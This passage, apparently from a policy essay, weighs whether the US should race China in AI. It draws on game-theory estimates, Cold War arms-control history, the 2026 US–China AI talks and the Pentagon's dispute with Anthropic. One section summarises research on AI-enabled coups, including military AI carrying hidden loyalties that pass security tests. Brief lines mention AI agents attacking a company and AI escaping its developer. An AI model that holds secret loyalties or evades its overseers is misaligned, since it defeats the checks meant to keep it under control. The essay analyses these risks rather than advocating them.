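| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Gan's example ends at 31.8 months because by then a cheater could no longer catch up before his three-year pause expired. The same assumptions imply that cooperation in a longer pause, such as the five years intended under Plan A, would fail after about three years.

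Cooperation would end even sooner with a closer rival. If China's own research ran at 27 per cent of the American pace, cooperation would last 8 months. At 42 per cent it would last 2.5 months, and at 71 per cent it would not hold at all. By Parrack's figures, China has between a third and a little over half as much compute as the United States.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, and some of Gan's assumptions are too pessimistic. He counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his own example the United States would still reach the final level of capability first. He also assumes that compute keeps growing as fast as before. An agreement that limited new chips or data centres would push the dates back, so the crude cap on gigawatts is more useful than it first appears.

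Other assumptions are too hopeful. Gan counts the expense of monitoring but not the danger of exposing secrets. He also relies on a credible threat to resume racing, but a country that thinks a race would probably end in disaster may prefer to keep waiting. When Gan uses the 80 per cent risk from his main scenario, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout in the first six months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

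Monitoring just strong enough to deter a breakout would still let an attempt succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. An agreement that relies on deterrence would restrain a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but not one that values victory much more highly.

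### How much verification is enough

The parties to an agreement must be able to detect a dangerous breach and respond before the cheat gains a serious advantage, but they do not need to detect every breach.

How hard an agreement is to check depends on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. By the same rough figure for chip speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, before any inspector was likely to notice. But developers have already released models trained with more computation than that, so the breach would not be dangerous by itself. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the limit at 10²⁷. The same site would need more than six years to reach that limit, and a site with 100,000 chips about eight months.

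Better algorithms would shorten these times. After two more years of progress at the past rate, the smaller site could do in under nine months what would take it six years today. An agreement that begins soon and lasts a year or two is therefore much more likely to meet the standard than one that begins later and lasts for decades, unless the longer agreement also stops most algorithmic research.

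Inspectors could probably detect a very large secret project in time, once they had counted the chips and installed equipment that engineers have yet to finish. The claim that the United States cannot rely on any agreement is therefore too strong. But nobody has shown that inspectors could detect a small project in time during a pause as long as Plan A's.

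## How rivals have responded to restraint and kept agreements

The United States and China have never agreed to slow AI development, so nobody knows how either would behave under such an agreement. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union several times had to decide whether to hold back without knowing whether the other would. The United States and China have also made each other a few promises about hacking and AI since 2015.

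### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests and announced that it would stop if the Western powers did. The United States and Britain completed their own tests first, and President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped. For the next 34 months none of the three countries held a nuclear test, although American scientists carried out nuclear experiments that they considered too small to count as tests.

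No treaty required the governments to stop nuclear testing. Each had declared that it would stop, and relied on its own instruments to watch the others. Explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but small ones underground looked much like earthquakes. Researchers at RAND also worked out that a country could muffle an underground blast by setting it off in a large cavity. The Geneva talks stalled over how many inspections would settle such doubts. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not resume unless the West did.

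Khrushchev broke that promise. In July 1961 he told his weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn, overruling the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who objected. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had set off more than 50, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. Khrushchev publicly blamed Western threats and French tests, which had begun in 1960. He was also facing a crisis over Berlin and was behind in missiles, and his designers had new bombs to test.

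The United States held an underground test within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to begin a full series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

This case supports people who doubt that a rival will hold back, but inspection would have solved only part of the problem. The tests themselves were easy to detect, since the Soviet Union announced them and one was a 50-megaton explosion. The Americans lacked warning of the preparations, and they had let their own readiness to test decline. A similar breakout in AI could be more damaging, because eight months is about the length of the whole American lead by most estimates.

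Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a narrower agreement less than two years later. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. None of the three has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since.

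### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. He gave up little, because germs were unpredictable on a battlefield, nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and American research risked teaching poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

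In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded soon after the signing. Together with the military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they got their first detailed account from inside Biopreparat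 only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief, since it had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about chemical weapons research. New methods in genetics also seemed likely to make weapons more effective, and a country could do this research in laboratories that looked like any others.

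This case is strong evidence against trusting a rival to hold back on AI. The Soviet Union did not hold back in response to Nixon's restraint, or even after signing an agreement to do so. But Nixon's decision would have been reasonable even if he had known that the Soviet Union would cheat, because the American nuclear arsenal still deterred an attack. The harm from misplaced trust depends on how well the trusting country can still protect itself.

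Countries later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose secrets from drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. Advocates of AI inspections face the same two objections.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to respond but did not wait for it. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

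Neither promise was legally binding, and neither government had a right to inspect the other's weapons. Even so, by one common estimate, the two sides withdrew about 17,000 weapons from service. Russia's record is less certain than America's. American officials later said that Russia had not done everything Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised, and Russia still has a large stock of tactical weapons.

Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree. Hardliners had tried to overthrow him in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons in several of its republics. Both governments were afraid that someone would steal a weapon or use one without permission. The weapons had also lost most of their purpose when the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe dissolved in July. Even if Gorbachev had done nothing, Bush could have kept his promises at little risk, because both countries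 kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

The withdrawals show that a country can start a round of mutual restraint by acting first, but they are weaker support for slowing frontier AI. Bush gave up weapons that his own commanders hardly wanted any more, whereas the United States would be giving up progress in a technology that both governments regard as central to their future power. A closer parallel would be if the United States gave up some use of AI that frightens both countries and has little value to either.

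### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Inspectors counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them and visited declared sites at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The treaty allowed these inspections for 13 years, until 2001.

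According to the American government, in 2008 Russia began flight-testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Russia's motives had changed by then. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that other countries, some of them near Russia, were building missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. China was one of them, and some American officials wanted to leave the treaty so that the United States could match China's missiles.

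The treaty held for about two decades, a long time by the standards of AI. But its history also shows how slowly a government may detect and respond to a violation. By the American account, Russia first tested the new missile about six years before the United States publicly accused it of a violation. Inspections had already ended, and they might have missed the missile anyway because they covered only declared sites.

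The INF Treaty is the best historical support for Anthropic's view that the United States will bargain better after increasing its lead. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe and also offered to negotiate about them. The Soviet delegates walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they came back in 1985 and eventually accepted much deeper cuts than the Americans made. The AI Futures Project, which would negotiate first, could reply that the deployment also made the early 1980s more dangerous, since some Soviet officials feared a surprise attack. The breakthrough came only after Gorbachev took power. He wanted to spend less on weapons, so historians cannot easily tell how much of his flexibility was due to American pressure.

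### The accord on commercial hacking

China is not the Soviet Union, and its own promises to the United States are more direct evidence of how it might behave.

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for complaints. The agreement was a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. It did not cover ordinary espionage, which both governments intended to continue.

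Obama had some leverage. In 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Obama's officials were preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen steeply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the publicity about Chinese hacking had also contributed. The remaining hackers were also becoming more skilful, so researchers may have missed some of their work.

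The improvement did not last. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies around the world on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose from annoying Washington.

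At best, the accord reduced one kind of theft for two or three years while the threat of sanctions was fresh. It was also hard to apply, because whether it prohibited a theft depended on the theft's purpose. If Chinese spies steal an aircraft engine design, the air force and a civilian manufacturer can both use it. An agreement against stealing AI models would face the same problem immediately.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

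American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting in Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Books Review calls this perhaps the most important commitment Biden secured on AI safety, but notes that the Geneva meeting was the only official AI dialogue of his term.

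The statement has no legal force, and neither country can check the other's compliance. An inspector who understood a nuclear command system well enough to be sure that no software could launch a missile would also know how to disable the system. China probably gave up nothing it wanted, since a leadership that guards its own authority has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. China may well keep the commitment for that reason, but it gives little evidence of whether China would accept a limit on something it does want.

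### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the two countries' first standing arrangement on AI. The White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' versions side by side.

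In the American version, the two countries have created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which officials will discuss the technology's possible benefits and dangers, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. In the Chinese version, these are called the AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and the next exchange is "in November". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term.

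These documents commit the governments to talk and to create a channel, but do not limit what either country may build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, explained the purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the countries would go on competing but needed to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this includes a commitment to slow AI development.

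Other American officials have wanted to limit the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

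China seems to want more from the dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November talks would cover. The article predicted that the two sides would first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if one failed to report. The article also called for more countries to have a say in governing AI, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out. It indicates what Beijing would like people to expect, but it does not show that China would accept strict reporting rules itself.

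Those definitions matter because the incident channel is still little more than an idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides might disagree, for example, about whether to report an incident like last summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. A Chinese government worried about loss of control would want to hear about it at once, but an American official might consider it a domestic matter.

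Governments tend to hide their accidents. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. Radioactive fallout crosses borders, so other countries can detect an accident that a government hides, but an AI system that escaped control inside a company's network might leave nothing for a foreign government to detect.

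A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The two countries also addressed this problem at the September summit by agreeing to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

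### The understanding in Shenzhen

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on the value of some minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against Chinese models used in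 cyberattacks.

This goes further than the Lima statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is weaker. Lima called for human "control", whereas Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", which would include an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets. The scope is also unclear, because he applied the principle to any military decision at one point and only to major operations at another. The narrower version might not cover a drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish.

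Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It is hard to see how either could verify the other's compliance, because a software update can switch a drone between waiting for an operator's permission and attacking without it.

Whether the new dialogue has met depends on whether talks on AI held during other meetings count. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), which explains why both governments then referred to a "next" exchange. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin on 24 November proposed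 that the talks turn next to what developers must do before releasing a model, but its photo caption still described the November round as scheduled. By the start of December neither government seemed to have announced a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The 2026 agreements are weak evidence for either side of the argument about racing. They show that China will discuss the dangers of AI, but they have not yet required either country to give up anything valuable.

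### Why some agreements held

The withdrawals of 1991 went ahead without inspections, and the missile treaty eventually failed despite 13 years of them, so inspection does not fully explain which promises governments kept. How much a government could gain by breaking its promise seems to matter at least as much.

| Commitment | Could the other side detect a breach? | Gain from breaking it | Result |
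|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes for large tests, not for preparations | New and larger bombs | Ended after 34 months |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Yes | Small, as underground tests were still legal | Held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | Secret weapons of uncertain use | Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes until 2001, then less reliably | Small at first, larger later | Held for about 20 years |
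| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Poorly | Small | Mostly kept, with doubts about Russia |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly | Valuable business secrets | Kept in part for two or three years |

A rival could detect a breach of an AI agreement more easily than a breach of a biological weapons agreement, but less easily than a breach of a missile agreement. Inspectors can stand outside a very large data centre and count what goes in, as they can at a missile plant. Research on algorithms is harder to monitor, as biological research is, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and the same work has peaceful uses. An agreement limited to large training runs would therefore have a better chance of being kept than one that covered all frontier research.

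Governments have often responded to an agreement by competing in whatever it left out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships, so navies competed in building cruisers, which it limited only in size. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to hold hundreds of tests there. If an agreement capped compute alone, American and Chinese companies would presumably put more effort into algorithms. The cap could still slow them down, but by less than the limit on compute would suggest.

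Shared interests are easier to find. Neither government gains if terrorists use a model to make a weapon or if an AI system escapes from its developer, just as neither Washington nor Moscow would have gained from a stolen warhead in 1991, so the incident channel has a reasonable chance of becoming useful. But two countries can both want to avoid disaster without being willing to give up much progress to avoid it. The Soviet Union and the United States both feared nuclear war throughout the moratorium, and Khrushchev still resumed testing.

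Keeping the gain from cheating small is the hardest condition to meet, at least for anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Breaking any of the promises in the table would not have let one superpower dominate the other, because each kept a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm its rival, a secret AI programme would tempt a government far more than Biopreparat did. If cheating would bring only a few months' advantage in an ordinary industry, the agreements of 1963 and 1987 are better guides. Either way, an agreement on AI would be easier to keep if each country first made sure it could survive the other's cheating, for instance by securing its nuclear command systems and repairing vulnerable software.

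China Books Review argued this spring that credible talks on governing AI would have to wait until China's capabilities matched America's, as serious nuclear arms control had waited for the Soviet Union to catch up. History only partly supports this. The Soviet Union signed arms control agreements in 1963, when it was far behind in long-range missiles, and in 1991, when it was falling apart. It could safely agree because it already had enough weapons to deter an attack, and China might likewise need security more than equality.

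China Books Review also proposed an arrangement that would not require equality. When a model crossed a defined threshold, its country would hold the model back long enough for defenders to repair their systems, and China would promise to do the same if it moved ahead. Anthropic came close to the American half of this arrangement with its limited release of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI and Moonshot did not copy its restraint when they had comparable models. Nobody had asked either company for a commitment, so Anthropic's restraint was unilateral, and the episode does not show how China would have treated a deal.

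### How much the cases can prove

These are a few cases out of many, and a different selection would give a different impression. Restraint could look foolish judged only by 1958 and 1972, or easy judged only by 1963 and 1991. Even if the six promises in the table were a random sample and three of them held, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent.

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments comply with most treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with modest agreements is therefore a poor guide to how governments would behave under a demanding one, such as a halt to frontier AI.

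Undetected cheating would also make the record look better than it is. Without Pasechnik's defection and the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Biological Weapons Convention might still seem successful.

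## Whether the United States can assume its own good intentions

The claim that an American lead in AI is better for the world than a Chinese one depends on what the US government would do with that lead. Americans who doubt that China would keep an agreement seldom ask this about their own government. Advocates often defend that claim by judging China by what it could do and the United States by what it intends to do.

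In a passage of his September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and that, even if they avoided those risks, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. He credits American companies with good intentions and worries about what a lead would allow China to do, but a lead of the same size would allow the United States to do the same.

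Judging the two countries differently may still be right. Most people worry less about a police officer's gun than a burglar's, because laws and superiors constrain the officer. An American lead would similarly be safer than its rival's if something reliably constrained the people who controlled the AI.

### Elections, courts and the people who carry out orders

American voters can remove a president, judges can overrule the government, and journalists can expose its wrongdoing. The Constitution also bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, whereas China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. Anthropic argues that elected governments should therefore be responsible for the most capable AI, since the political system in which companies build it will shape the rules for its use.

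The Chinese government has already used AI to repress Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Anthropic says that security agencies there use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere. Anthropic gains from the comparison with China, but independent investigators support much of what it says. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang in 2019 and found that it flagged people for behaviour such as avoiding their front door or using too much electricity. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and others might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government would probably use more powerful AI for repression too.

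Powerful AI could weaken the constraints on a democratic government. Anthropic observes that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this need. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to democracies. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

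Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then help with a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gather power until they could take over.

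A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows of it has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot involving 500 people would stay secret less than 1 per cent of the time, but one involving ten would do so about 90 per cent of the time.

These dangers depend on AI considerably more capable than today's, and those involving robots also depend on factories that can mass-produce them. AI could also strengthen the constraints. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, but a well-designed AI system could refuse it every time. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to write rules against helping with coups, inspect their models for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones among several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Someone has to decide which orders a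 military AI system should refuse, and in 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers went to court over a dispute of this kind.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, recounts that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept those terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

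Amodei gave his reasons that day in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He thought today's models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. A promise to use AI only lawfully would therefore still allow a good deal of surveillance.

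The Pentagon also had a democratic argument. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belonged to the military and said its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use.

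After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei had said the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

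Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued separate designations under two laws, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August, when she found that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of its views. The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

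On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remained in effect.

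On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He noted that in three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The dispute supports both sides of the argument about American intentions. A company publicly refused its country's armed forces, sued them, won one of its two cases and stayed in business. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. But the Pentagon found another supplier almost at once, and Lin's August ruling came more than five months after the designation. If AI began to advance much faster, a government might have time to act before a court could rule.

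The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted no supplier to rule out mass surveillance, not that it was planning any. A company's contract also isn't a good substitute for a law, because a company can drop its conditions when it needs the money, and a government can choose a company that has none. Congress could limit both uses for every supplier.

### How much the American checks have weakened

Two organisations that rate democracies found that the United States became less free in 2025, though they disagree about how much. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) cut the country's score from 84 to 81 out of 100 but still rates it "Free". Freedom House reports that none of the 88 countries in that category fell further.

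The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg found a much steeper fall. America's score on the institute's Liberal Democracy Index dropped by 24 per cent in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries (*US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*, 2026). V-Dem also put American freedom of expression at its lowest since the Second World War, according to Stelter (2026). Both organisations rely on experts' judgements, but V-Dem's index particularly emphasises whether courts and the legislature constrain the executive. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) says those checks have weakened severely under the second Trump administration.

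China remains far less free than the United States on either measure. Freedom House gave it 9 out of 100 in its 2025 edition, and V-Dem classes it as a closed autocracy. The American decline still affects the argument for competing, because that argument depends on the checks that V-Dem found weaker. The lead would go to whichever government held office when the technology arrived, however well earlier governments had behaved.

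### Companies that gain from the race

American AI companies have done much to spread the idea that their country must beat China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they used this idea, drawing on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

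Companies have since used the same warning to oppose safety rules and for many other purposes. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said California's SB 1047, a bill requiring developers to test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration before the administration's 2025 AI plan. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright rules on training data.

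Some of those who gave these warnings also made money from the government's response. Palantir and the data company Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. Nobody can tell how much of this money resulted from their warnings, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

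Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the United States and China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, so a politician who accepts that America must beat China still has little idea which policy to choose.

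The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic. It also funded two of the research organisations that, by Transformer's own account, shaped President Biden's chip restrictions. Transformer discloses this, and readers can allow for it as they would for a company's interest in a contract.

A person who gains from a claim can still be right about it. British aircraft makers stood to profit from rearmament in the 1930s, and Germany was in fact building an air force. But the person's word is weaker evidence, because they might say the same thing if it were false. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that China is racing. A company that stands to gain from the claim would make it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. Hearing the company make the claim should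 raise the estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent.

Test results, chip counts and Chinese government documents are still useful evidence when a company cites them. The American government's tests of Chinese models, for example, support the claim that China is close behind, whether or not companies make that claim too. But the companies' influence is a good reason to check which evidence they left out. Transformer points out, for instance, that Beijing's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

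A company is more believable when acting on its words costs it money. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But sincere people can favour rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he says about the danger, yet finds that all his proposals for slowing AI would benefit Anthropic. Karpf would rather have the government set and enforce the rules than let the industry design its own.

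### Why Beijing cannot rely on American goodwill

American planners who prepare for what China could do, regardless of its intentions, can hardly object if Chinese planners treat the United States the same way. Neither government can easily tell whether the other's intentions are good, which is part of why a security dilemma is so hard to escape.

Beijing also has specific reasons to doubt American intentions. The White House's 2025 plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance". In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies use a lead in AI to offer authoritarian countries a choice between, according to Transformer, becoming liberal democracies that share in the economic benefits and facing a superior military equipped with AI. The Chinese Communist Party would see this as a plan to remove it from power, even if Amodei sees it as a generous offer.

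Assurances from companies would not help much. Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

American policy can also reverse after an election. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, but it left the agreement in 2018 under a new president. In 2025 it bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the Trump administration maintained that it did not need Congress's approval. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to deter such an attack, but a Chinese leader who expected American AI to make those weapons useless would have little reason to feel protected by them.

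The best historical evidence of America's goodwill is that it did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. But it had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an American attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. America's restraint then is weak evidence of how an American government would behave if it could dominate its rivals at almost no risk.

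### What the United States could credibly promise

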